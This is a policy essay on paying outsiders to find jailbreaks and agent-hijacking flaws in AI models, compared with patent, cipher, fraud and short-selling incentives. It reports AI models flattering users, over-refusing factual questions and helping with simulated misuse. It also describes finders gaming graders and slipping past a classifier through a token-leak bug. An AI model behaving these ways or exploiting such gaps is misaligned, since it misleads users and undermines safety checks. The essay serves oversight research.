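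A vetted group failed over two months, while an open crowd succeeded within a week. The crowd may have been better, but it also faced a much more permissive system and different questions. A regulator could not tell which of these differences explained the result unless the same people attacked both versions. It would at least need to measure how many harmless requests the tested version refuses, and check that the released version refuses as many. Otherwise Alder, the invented developer, could submit a very strict version for testing and launch a looser one.

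Anthropic announced another round in 2025 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offering up to $25,000 for breaking unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) probably report the results in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, under their "last-generation" system, which guarded the same model. They then paid finders to attack three newer designs. The table covers the first three of these systems and counts jailbreaks that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the full detail.

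| System | Queries from finders | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the first system got it to answer all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The second system had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

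The second system was probably harder to break, but the evidence is only two successes. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The third system's figure isn't quite comparable, because Anthropic had replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards by then. A regulator that wants to compare models by how often finders succeed would have to keep the questions and rewards the same and pay for a lot of searching.

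The third system also shows how misleading an unclaimed prize can be. The bounty offered a top reward of $35,000, and no single jailbreak drew answers to all eight questions in roughly the detail of an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final design held out for more than 1,700 hours of paid searching, though the footnote makes it hard to know how reassuring that is.

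Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the footnote and other awkward findings. Sharma and colleagues report that the best entries in the first bounty mostly exploited the grading. Some finders reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless. Others got the model to give very long answers, which were likely to contain some of the points on the grader's list. In the public challenge, the grader was an AI model that refused to grade about 1% of submissions, presumably because of their content, and 10% on one question.

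One report in the first bounty seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but the finder had benefited from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak, since the classifier itself had worked. That is a reasonable way to score a classifier, but a regulator should count any route through the whole system, because someone seeking dangerous instructions would not care which component had failed.

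### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's early contests were open to almost anyone. The ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 invited general comments on a released product, and Levermore found that it had taught the company's researchers little. In August 2025 OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for previously unknown weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just published for anyone to download. The judges came from OpenAI and other AI companies. Entrants could run the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch or restrict them. The contest could inform OpenAI's next model, but it came too late to protect existing copies of gpt-oss-20b.

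The biology bounties are narrower. The two from 2025 covered the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 invitation that it had already deployed the model. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

In April 2026 OpenAI opened applications for a bounty round on GPT-5.5, limited to the model running in its Codex desktop app. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the winning prompt had to get the model to answer five questions from a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system. The first person to succeed would get $25,000, and OpenAI could choose to pay for partial successes. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and made the programme permanent.

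Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rules offered the full top reward only to the first finder. Paying only the first finder gives people the most reason to start searching, and a successful claim would show a regulator that at least one universal jailbreak exists. Paying for each new one gives finders a reason to continue after the first success, which is more useful to a developer that wants to fix several classes of weakness.

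The increase from $25,000 to $50,000 is hard to interpret, because OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of entrants, the hours they spent or the number of successes. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won it, or because somebody had and it wanted to find more weaknesses.

In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that aren't ordinary security flaws, such as attackers hijacking a user's agent or people getting around account bans (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI excludes most jailbreaks from the programme, and gives as examples those that make a model rude or produce information easily found with a search engine. It runs private programmes for dangerous subjects such as biology. It may still pay for an unlisted flaw in the public programme if the flaw leads directly to harm and the company can fix it with a specific step.

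A hijacking attack qualifies for a bounty only if it works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports quicker to check, since staff need few runs to see whether an attack works. But an attack that works one time in ten would earn its finder nothing, even though an attacker who sent it to 1,000 agents would hijack about 100 of them.

The announcement also does not say how many runs staff use to decide whether an attack qualifies, which affects who gets paid when an attack's success rate is near the threshold. Suppose staff try an attack 20 times and require at least ten successes. An attack that works 45% of the time would pass about 41% of the time, and one that works 55% of the time would fail about 25% of the time. A regulator could reduce these errors by specifying a larger number of runs.

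### What the developer decides

Finders in these programmes have little protection against a developer that doesn't want to pay or doesn't want publicity. Anthropic awards bounties at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal grading scale. Participants sign a secrecy agreement that lets them say the programme exists and that they take part. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the safeguards and models, or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI also requires a secrecy agreement for its biology programme.

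Some secrecy is easy to justify, because publishing the questions would let developers and finders prepare for those questions alone, and a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. It is harder to justify requiring a finder to get permission to describe a repaired weakness years later. While that rule stands, the public depends on the developer to report how well its safeguards worked.

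Developers also judge whether public claims about their own models are true. Eduard Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined outputs that a researcher claimed came from Claude Fable 5. It concluded that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it had an interest in the answer. An organiser that held the logs and ran the prompts itself could have settled the dispute.

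Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks would partly limit this discretion by allowing its staff to raise the level that the scoring produces but never lower it. A developer following this rule couldn't downgrade a serious finding after scoring it, though it could still score the finding too low to begin with.

Anthropic also expects Fable 5's safeguards to block red teaming and bug bounty work, because the same requests could come from a criminal. A finder might therefore get no help from Fable 5 in looking for weaknesses in a competitor's agent. A regulator that wants capable finders may have to arrange less restricted access for them, as Anthropic already does for some defenders with its Mythos models.

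People who find a flaw can have trouble reaching the right programme. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and that only three of the 12 systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports. Their own system, FLARE-AI, lets a finder send one report to several developers. This would help with jailbreaks that work on many models, but it doesn't change who judges the report or who pays for it.

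### Are the rewards too low?

The payments look small for the hours involved. Anthropic's first bounty paid an average of about $20 for each estimated hour of searching, and the public challenge paid about $15, with many people earning nothing. Someone who collected $35,000 for the 100-hour jailbreak would have made $350 an hour, but if only one in 20 people succeeds after 100 hours of work, the average is $17.50.

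OpenAI can also pay considerably more for an ordinary software flaw than for a jailbreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the company will now pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical flaw. In July, the reward for a universal biology jailbreak of the newest model in its programme was $50,000. The normal maximum for a critical flaw in a core product, however, is $30,000 before bonuses.

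A company has understandable reasons to price the two differently. A software flaw can expose its customers' data, so the company bears much of the damage, whereas the victims of a biological weapon would mostly be strangers to it. The company also has to compete with criminals who would buy a software flaw. And a developer that expects people to keep finding jailbreaks may worry about the total bill. These reasons are guesses, because OpenAI's July announcement doesn't say how the company arrived at $50,000. The first should concern a regulator, because it means a developer will value these findings at less than they are worth to the public.

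Higher rewards might not lead to proportionally more searching. Thousands of people tried Anthropic's public challenge, which offered no money for its first two days, so curiosity and reputation attract some finders. But Google's records suggest that higher rewards draw more of the best work, and the people who broke Anthropic's third system needed substantial effort and automated tools. People who have to pay for computing will consider the reward more carefully than hobbyists do.

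How a developer divides the money also affects what finders improve and report. Anthropic moved rewards from partial successes towards universal jailbreaks, and added 5% for each answer that reached three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model gives. This reduced a problem in the first bounty, where finders had no reason to improve an answer once it had reached half the detail. But a finder with a jailbreak that works on four questions now has less reason to report it.

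Free access is also a reward, and some people join for that alone. When counting queries, Cunningham and colleagues excluded users whose requests the classifiers blocked no more than 5% of the time, because they might not have been attacking the system. Anthropic later replaced the credits it had given participants with access to a special version of the model, partly to prevent misuse. An organiser that requires finders to record their hours would need a similar check on whether they were attacking the system.

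### Could the search itself spread dangerous knowledge?

A biology bounty asks people to extract the information that the safeguards exist to withhold. A successful participant may get a dangerous answer, and certainly gets a method for extracting more. The list of questions could show a would-be attacker which steps matter. Grading adds to the danger by confirming which answers are right. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult, while participants in its challenge got an immediate verdict from the grader.

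Developers respond mainly by choosing their finders. Anthropic selected people for its first bounty partly on their ethical judgement, and applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty give their affiliation and experience. Vetting reduces the number of finders. Fewer than a quarter of the 800 applicants to Anthropic's first bounty became active participants, although some of the others simply lost interest. A secrecy agreement lets a developer punish a leak but not undo it. Levermore's secure terminals would give firmer control than Anthropic's programme, in which finders create an ordinary developer account.

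Anthropic also used questions whose answers were not hazardous. This could let a finder prove that the safeguards fail without learning anything dangerous. But the choice of questions strongly affected the result in the first bounty, where about four reports contained answers to the hardest question and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend questions close to those a malicious person would need answered, which are the ones an organiser would least like to hand out.

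An organiser could have a large group of finders attack safeguards trained to protect a harmless stand-in subject, such as an invented manufacturing process. A few cleared specialists could then test whether the successful methods also work on the real subject. This approach would let many more people take part safely, but it would miss weaknesses specific to the real subject, and the developer would have to build the stand-in safeguards in the few weeks before launch.

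The objection applies much less to most other weaknesses. Someone who shows that an email agent can be hijacked learns how to attack that agent, but the developer can then fix it, whereas dangerous biological knowledge stays dangerous after every jailbreak has been fixed. A regulator could therefore reasonably open the agent tests to anyone and restrict who can take part in tests involving weapons, which is roughly how OpenAI divides its programmes now.

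### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings in August. There were no prizes, and all the models were already public. Each company switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the products customers used.

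Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. All the models except o3 tended, to some degree, to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

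The exercise is evidence that competitors can examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. Both companies found useful information, and each reported where the other's models did better. But neither could delay the other's launch or earn anything by finding more, and either could have declined to take part. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how Birch would behave if a finding were worth millions to it, or of whether two companies that test each other at every release would become lenient.

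Access also depended on goodwill. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms, which bar customers from using the model to build competing products, but said it would still allow safety testing. The organiser of a regulated scheme would have to guarantee access, because an unrelated dispute could otherwise end the tests.

Neither company appears to have published a second round. The closest equivalent since then came in June 2026, when Amazon, which also builds its own models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had arranged that test or agreed how to handle its results. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials before the government acted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's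 request, thought the response was far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that software defenders normally ask.

Anthropic afterwards opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help the government's testers. Competitors are helping Anthropic draft its severity scale, but it has not promised them access to models before release.

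## Laws and competitions that reward rivals for finding faults

No AI developer appears to have offered a competitor money for breaking its model. However, US drug law has rewarded companies for challenging their rivals' patents since 1984. Its record shows that a large reward can attract a lot of searching for faults, and that the target can easily pay the searchers to stop. Public contests between ciphers, rewards for reporting fraud against the US government, and short selling of stocks also have long records.

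### Drug patents

Competitors normally have to wait for a drug's patents to expire before they can sell cheap copies, known as generics. Some of these patents are invalid, and others don't cover the copy a competitor wants to sell, but proving this in court is expensive. If one generic company paid for the lawsuit and won, the others could also enter the market and drive the price down, so each would rather let somebody else sue.

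The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 rewards generic drug companies for challenging patents. The first to challenge a drug's patents can win 180 days in which no other generic may compete with its own. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, call this exclusivity a "bounty", worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a best-selling drug. The bounty grows with the drug's sales, and buyers fund it through the higher prices they pay until more generics arrive, so nobody has to set its size or pay it from a budget.

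The company that owns a drug lists its patents in a public register at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which doesn't check whether they are valid or relevant. A challenger that wants to sell a copy of the drug tells the FDA that a listed patent is invalid or doesn't cover the copy. If the owner sues within 45 days, the FDA normally delays approving the copy for up to 30 months while a court decides.

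Patent challenges by generic drug companies became routine. Hemphill and Sampat followed 826 drugs approved between 1985 and 2020 and found that generic companies challenged patents on 21% of those approved in 1985–1987, 55% of those approved in 2000–2002 and nearly 80% of those approved in 2005–2010. The share is lower for later drugs, probably in part because they have been on the market for less time.

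The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, found that generic companies won 73% of the patent cases that courts decided between 1992 and June 2002. Later work by Hemphill and Sampat found that patent owners won 92% of decided cases about a drug's active ingredient but only 32% of those about secondary matters, such as a new formulation or use. These percentages exclude settled cases, so they don't show how an average patent would fare in court.

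Drug companies responded by filing more patents. The median drug had one listed patent in the first years of the Act and seven by 2012–2014. Even so, drugs that first faced an approved generic between 2000 and 2023 had been on the market for an average of 13.0 years, rather than the 17.5 years they would have had if generics had waited for the last patent to expire. That average has changed little since 2000, so challenges seem to have roughly offset the extra patents without shortening monopolies further. A developer facing regular prize contests might also respond defensively, for example by adding filters that slow finders down more than they slow criminals.

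Some critics think the reward is too large and encourages companies to challenge everything, hoping to win a few cases. Hemphill and Sampat answer that challengers concentrate on weak patents on important drugs, where further review is most useful. *Pharma Patent Challenges* (2026), a study from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, argues in response that a patent on something other than the active ingredient can be a drug's main protection, as it was for AZT, the first AIDS treatment. A validator could make a similar mistake by grading a weakness by its category instead of by what an attacker could do with it.

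### When the patent owner pays the challenger

Suppose a drug earns its maker $800 million a year without competition. With one generic on sale, the maker earns $400 million and the generic company earns $150 million. Both companies are therefore better off if the maker pays the generic company between $150 million and $400 million a year to stay off the market, while buyers keep paying the full price. Critics call these deals "pay for delay".

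Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, made such a deal in 2006 with Actavis, the first company to challenge its patent. Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, and two other companies a total of $72 million. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The FTC argued the services were worth little.

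The Hatch-Waxman Act made it worthwhile for a brand-name drug maker to pay off the first generic company to challenge its patent, because later applicants usually have to wait until the first has sold its generic for 180 days. Without that wait, other challengers could take its place, and the payment would normally be pointless. If the first challenger forfeits its exclusivity, no other company inherits it. The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) compares a deal with the first challenger to a cork in a bottle. Of the 218 settlements that companies reported from fiscal year 2004 to 2009, 66 combined a payment with a delay, and 51 of those were with the first challenger.

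Settlements with a payment kept generics off the market an average of nearly 17 months longer than other settlements, weighted by sales. Companies chose whether to pay, so differences between the drugs may explain some of this gap. The FTC estimated that the delays cost buyers $3.5 billion a year. Its estimates ranged from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion under other assumptions about the length of the delay and the number of settlements. Jon Leibowitz, the FTC's chairman at the time, complained in an agency statement that generic companies were now competing to be the first paid off instead of the first to reach the market.

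The number of paid delays followed what the courts allowed. The FTC credits its investigations and lawsuits with deterring such deals from 1999 to 2004. Appeals courts began to uphold them in 2005, and the deals multiplied. In *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), which concerned the AndroGel deal, the U.S. Supreme Court held five to three that such settlements can break antitrust law. The counts below come from the FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*.

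| Fiscal year | All final settlements | With payment and delay | Same, without deals that only covered legal fees under $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2009 | 68 | 19 | 11 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| 2015 | 170 | 14 | 5 |
| 2017 | 226 | 20 | 3 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

The last column rises when courts tolerate the deals and falls when they don't, which is better evidence that enforcement matters than a single fall would be. But companies also found less obvious ways to pay. In 2012, before the ruling, 19 of the 40 suspect deals included a promise by the patent owner not to sell its own generic version, according to the FTC. In 23 later deals, the generic company could enter the market but sell only a limited quantity. FTC staff treat such limits as possible payments, because a small enough limit lets both companies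 keep the price high. So the zero for 2021 doesn't mean nobody was paid to hold back.

The Supreme Court's reasoning could help an AI regulator too. Patent owners had argued that a court could not judge a settlement without first deciding whether the patent was valid. The majority answered that a large, unexplained payment is itself a sign that the patent is weak. If a regulator found that Alder, the invented developer, had paid a finder a large sum it could not explain, the regulator could reasonably suspect a serious weakness before anyone had identified it.

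A prize scheme should also prevent one finder from blocking others. If a finder withdraws a report or misses a deadline, the prize should pass to the next person who found the same weakness. An organiser could require developers and finders to disclose every agreement between them, as Congress required of drug companies in 2003. Since 2018 drug companies have also had to file side agreements signed within 30 days of a settlement. Earlier remedies for silence payments, such as routing all contact through the organiser, would miss a payment that Alder hid in an ordinary contract to buy computing power or data from its rival, Birch.

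### Contests between ciphers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, uses public competitions to choose many of the ciphers that protect computers and phones. Anyone may enter a design. NIST publishes the entries, and anyone, including rival entrants, may attack them. NIST pays no prizes. Entrants hope their design will become a standard, and researchers who break a design can publish the attack and build a reputation.

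Cryptography contests don't catch every weakness in the entries, according to Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has organised one and entered others. He was replying on Twitter in 2020 to a user who argued that competitors police each other, because anyone who wants to win will publish any weakness they find in a rival's entry. Bernstein (2020) gave the example of Rijndael, which won NIST's contest for a general-purpose cipher in 2000 and is now known as AES. Its supporters thought a common way of programming it was safe from attackers who measure how long a computer takes to run it, and nobody publicly showed otherwise until years after it became a standard.

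The best statistics come from NIST's contest for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) follows the 69 designs that NIST posted in 2017. Attackers had broken 21 by the end of the first round, about a year later, and another 12 by November 2023. The paper counts a design as broken if its smallest version was easier to break than the minimum NIST had set. By that measure at least 48% of the designs were broken, and Bernstein warns that the true share could be much higher.

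NIST chose 28 of the unbroken designs for the second round and passed over the other 20. Attackers later broke ten of the 28 but only two of the 20. People may have stopped attacking designs that could no longer win, just as drug companies challenge the patents with the most money at stake. That seems at least as likely as NIST having chosen badly. Bernstein co-designed several entries and has gone to court to get NIST's records of the contest, so he has an interest in how the contest looks, but his list relies on published attacks that others can check.

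Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. An earlier attack by Beullens had weakened it, but its designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements. In February 2022, Beullens showed in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* how to recover a secret key for the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Beullens estimated that breaking the finalist version would take about 256 times as much work, which is well within reach of a government or a large company.

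Beullens and his employer both had reasons to want Rainbow eliminated. He worked at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, and IBM researchers had helped design the other two finalists, Dilithium and Falcon. NIST chose both as standards in July 2022, according to SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis*. Beullens had also co-designed LUOV, a competing signature scheme that dropped out after a team led by Jintai Ding, one of Rainbow's inventors, broke it.

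These rival cryptographers tried hard to break each other's work, which is encouraging for a scheme in which AI developers would attack one another's models. Their motives also mattered little, because anyone with a computer could run the attack and see whether it worked. But two AI companies could keep a truce more easily than cryptographers could, since the companies would face each other at every release and have far more money to lose. Cryptographers also build careers by publishing breaks, while an AI company's staff answer to an employer that may prefer not to publicize flaws.

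The NIST contest seems to have prompted the search for weaknesses in Rainbow. The scheme dates from 2005, and Beullens writes that progress in attacking it had apparently levelled off after 2008, until its entry into the contest motivated more work.

A few months after Rainbow was broken, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. Their attack took about 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to Communications of the ACM. NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round only weeks earlier. The two researchers seem to have had little to gain from removing a competitor, because NIST had already passed over SABER, their colleagues' candidate for the same job, and chosen a different winner.

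Microsoft, whose researchers had helped to design SIKE, offered prizes of $5,000 and $50,000 in its *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) for breaking two versions shrunk to make the problem easier. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize after 80 days, using a known method and a lot of computing. The larger prize went unclaimed for more than 13 months, until Castryck and Decru won it with new mathematics.

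A regulator watching those prizes would have wrongly concluded that the design was sound. A known method broke the smaller version, but the larger one resisted every attack for over a year. The attack that finally broke it also broke the full-size version. Prizes for weakened targets are useful for measuring known methods, but they can give little warning of a method nobody has thought of. The $50,000 prize also probably did not cause the discovery, since the result would have made the two researchers well known anyway.

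Weakened targets can also have faults that the real ones lack. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models attack ciphers. Many of the ciphers had to be shrunk to make them breakable, which sometimes introduced new flaws that the models then exploited. An organiser that let a large group practise on harmless stand-in safeguards would have to check for the same problem.

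*CryptanalysisBench* also shows how cheap checking can be. An AI agent writes a program that attacks a cipher, and a separate program holds the secret key and answers only the questions that the rules allow. If the attack wins, the checker runs it again with new random keys. No person has to judge the result. This works for attacks that a computer can finish, while a proof that a cipher is weaker than promised, but still too strong to break in practice, needs an expert. With this method, Fluri and colleagues found that five AI models each broke between 65% and 86% of 49 ciphers with known practical breaks. The models also found a few flaws that apparently nobody had reported. (Three of the paper's eight co-authors work at Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 model did best.)

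The closest equivalent in AI is testing whether agents can be hijacked. If the organiser plants a secret in a simulated email account, a program can count how often attacks extract it. Tests of weapons knowledge still need an expert's judgement. The NIST record suggests that rivals' motives matter less where checking is mechanical, so a regulator might admit rivals to the agent tests first.

Reviewers can still miss serious flaws in ciphers. One entry, Round2, had a simple, fast and complete break that nobody noticed for two years, which Bernstein (2020) took as evidence that reviewers were "dangerously overloaded". Organisers can also report flaws without enough evidence. According to Bernstein's later study, NIST announced an attack on pqNTRUsign and then admitted that it had no concrete attack. AI models that attack ciphers could do some of the reviewers' work.

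*Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) makes the broader criticism that a contest can reward the wrong quality. Its running example is speed. Faster ciphers often have smaller safety margins, so a contest that favours speed can favour designs that are closer to being broken. Ranking AI models only by how often attacks succeed would instead favour overcautious models.

### Rewards for reporting fraud

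Under the False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, a private person who knows of fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf. The offender may have to repay three times the loss. The person who sued gets 15–25% of the money if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25–30% if it doesn't. Only the first person to file over a given fraud can collect. Competitors can use the law, but most of the people who sue are current or former employees of the accused organization.

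The suit stays secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, so that the government can investigate before the company knows. The person who sued can drop the case only if the Justice Department and the court both consent. In drug patent cases, by contrast, the challenger and the patent owner can settle between themselves. US courts have generally refused to enforce a private promise not to sue if the government didn't yet know about the fraud. A legislature could similarly void any contract in which a finder agrees to keep a weakness from the organiser.

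*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the US stock market regulator 7%. People who report health care fraud are more likely to qualify for a reward, because the government pays for much of American health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

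The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. But the gap is large, and the study found little sign that reputation motivated anyone except journalists in big cases. Money also compensated employees for a serious risk. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties substantially changed.

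Later studies suggest that these rewards work. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, used differences in how favourably US courts treat people who sue. Stronger financial incentives led to more suits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them, so the extra suits don't seem to have been mostly worthless. Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that large fraud cases involving Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, with settlements of $1.9 billion, prevented roughly $19 billion of further spending in five years.

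Rewards don't expose every fault. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based this on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002, when its former clients had to hire new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny. A regulator could use the same method on AI models by occasionally choosing one at random, searching it much more deeply, and comparing the results with what finders had reported.

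The best-known abuse is filing a weak suit in the hope of a settlement. The Justice Department joins only a minority of suits, and those have brought in most of the money recovered. The reward can also tempt people to wait, because it grows with the loss. Suppose a company overcharges the government by $1 million a month. An employee who sues after one year and receives 20% of three times the loss gets $7.2 million. Suing after two years would bring $14.4 million, so waiting pays if the chance that somebody else sues first is below 50%. A fixed bounty for finding a weakness in an AI model wouldn't grow this way, but a share of a fine based on actual harm would.

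The match to AI is closest for things that outsiders can't find by testing, however large the prize. An employee may know that Alder hid bad test results or gave the organiser a stricter model than the one it plans to sell. Proving this would require documents and witnesses, and could take far longer than the weeks before launch.

### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who sells 100,000 borrowed shares at $50 and buys them back at $45 makes $500,000, less fees. An investor who discovers that a company has been lying about its accounts can therefore profit by shorting its shares and publishing the evidence. The investor can make this money without anyone announcing a prize or a validator approving the claim.

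Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied US companies that regulators accused of misstating their accounts. Short sellers' bets against these companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose most where it was serious. Misconduct also came to light sooner at companies that attracted more short selling, and their share prices were less inflated in the meantime. Short sellers may have sped up discovery, or they may have been drawn to frauds that were about to collapse, but either way they were good at spotting real problems well before the public did.

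A short seller can profit as much from a false accusation as from a true one, if the share price falls before anyone can refute it. Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017. In *Short and Distort* (2020), he reports that share prices typically fell and then sharply recovered, a sign that many of the attacks were misleading, and he estimates the total mispricing at more than $20 billion. An author whose pseudonym loses credibility can start again under a new one. This is a strong argument for checking finders' identities, even if the organiser does not publish them.

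Authorities can err the other way by protecting the company. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned new bets against the payments company Wirecard for two months and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on Wirecard's accounts. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing. An AI regulator that had just approved a model might also be slow to believe a rival who called it unsafe.

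Short selling has already been used to bet on computer security flaws. MedSec, a small firm, found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to the short seller Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the bet did. Muddy Waters published the findings in August 2016, and St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude rejected the claims, and researchers at the University of Michigan questioned some of the evidence. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that attackers could exploit the equipment that connects the devices to the internet, and the company released a fix. In August 2017 it offered an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

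So the finding was at least partly real, and patients waited more than four months for a repair to a publicly known weakness. If Alder's shares traded on a stock exchange, a finder with a jailbreak could also bet against them before publishing. A $1 million bet would earn $50,000 if the shares fell 5%, more than twice the $20,000 bounty. The organiser would need to ban finders and their employers from trading in the shares of any developer in the scheme. It could enforce the ban more easily against vetted finders than against an anonymous crowd.

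### How the four compare

| Institution | Who confirms the fault | Reward | When the public learns | Room for collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug patents | A court, often after a year or more | 180 days of exclusive sales, worth hundreds of millions for a best-seller | During the lawsuit | High, because paying one challenger can block the rest |
| Cipher contests | Anyone who can run the attack | Reputation, a better chance for a rival entry, and occasionally a sponsor's prize | On publication, often before a repair exists | Low, because others can find and publish the same break |
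| Fraud rewards | The Justice Department and a court, often over years | 15–30% of the money recovered | When the court lifts secrecy | Limited, because the government must consent before a suit is dropped |
| Short selling | Nobody in advance; the share price reacts first | The fall in the share price | When the seller chooses | Low between seller and target, but sellers can spread false claims |

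An AI prize scheme would resemble cipher contests in how quickly a validator could check many of its reports, but the money at stake would be closer to that in drug patents. Nobody had much reason to pay Beullens to keep quiet about Rainbow, because its designers were mostly academics with no sales to protect. Alder might lose millions from a week's delay, so the absence of bribery in cipher contests is weak evidence of how it would behave. The drug record is a better guide, even though patents have nothing technical in common with AI models.

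Publicity differs from the other features because more of it isn't always better. Cryptographers can publish a break at once because the ciphers in a contest usually aren't in use yet. An attack on an unreleased AI model may also work on models already in use, so the method has to stay secret for a while. Secrecy also has a drawback, since a fraud suit can stay sealed while the fraud continues.

Three of these institutions also gave searchers far more time than they would have before a model's launch. Short sellers built up their bets over 19 months, patent challenges can start four years after a drug's approval, and SIKE spent nearly five years in the NIST contest before anyone broke it. A six-week search would have missed most of the serious faults they exposed, so the organiser should keep paying outsiders to find the same kinds of weakness after the model is on sale.

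## What current law requires and what it blocks

Congress passed a statute creating a bounty for challenging drug patents. The EU, the US federal government and the three US states with laws on frontier AI have no similar law for finding weaknesses in AI models. Some of their rules require testing, and Illinois will soon require outside audits, but a developer can comply with all of them without paying anyone for finding a weakness.

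| Rules | What developers do | Before release? | Who chooses the testers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Red-team the model, with or without outsiders | Mainly before | The developer | The developer |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions | Before, with more outside access afterwards | The developer | The developer |
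| US executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Give the government early access | Before | The government tests, and helps choose other early users | Taxpayers, with no provision for paying anyone else |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish how far outsiders took part in assessing risks | No test required, but a report is due by release | The developer | The developer |
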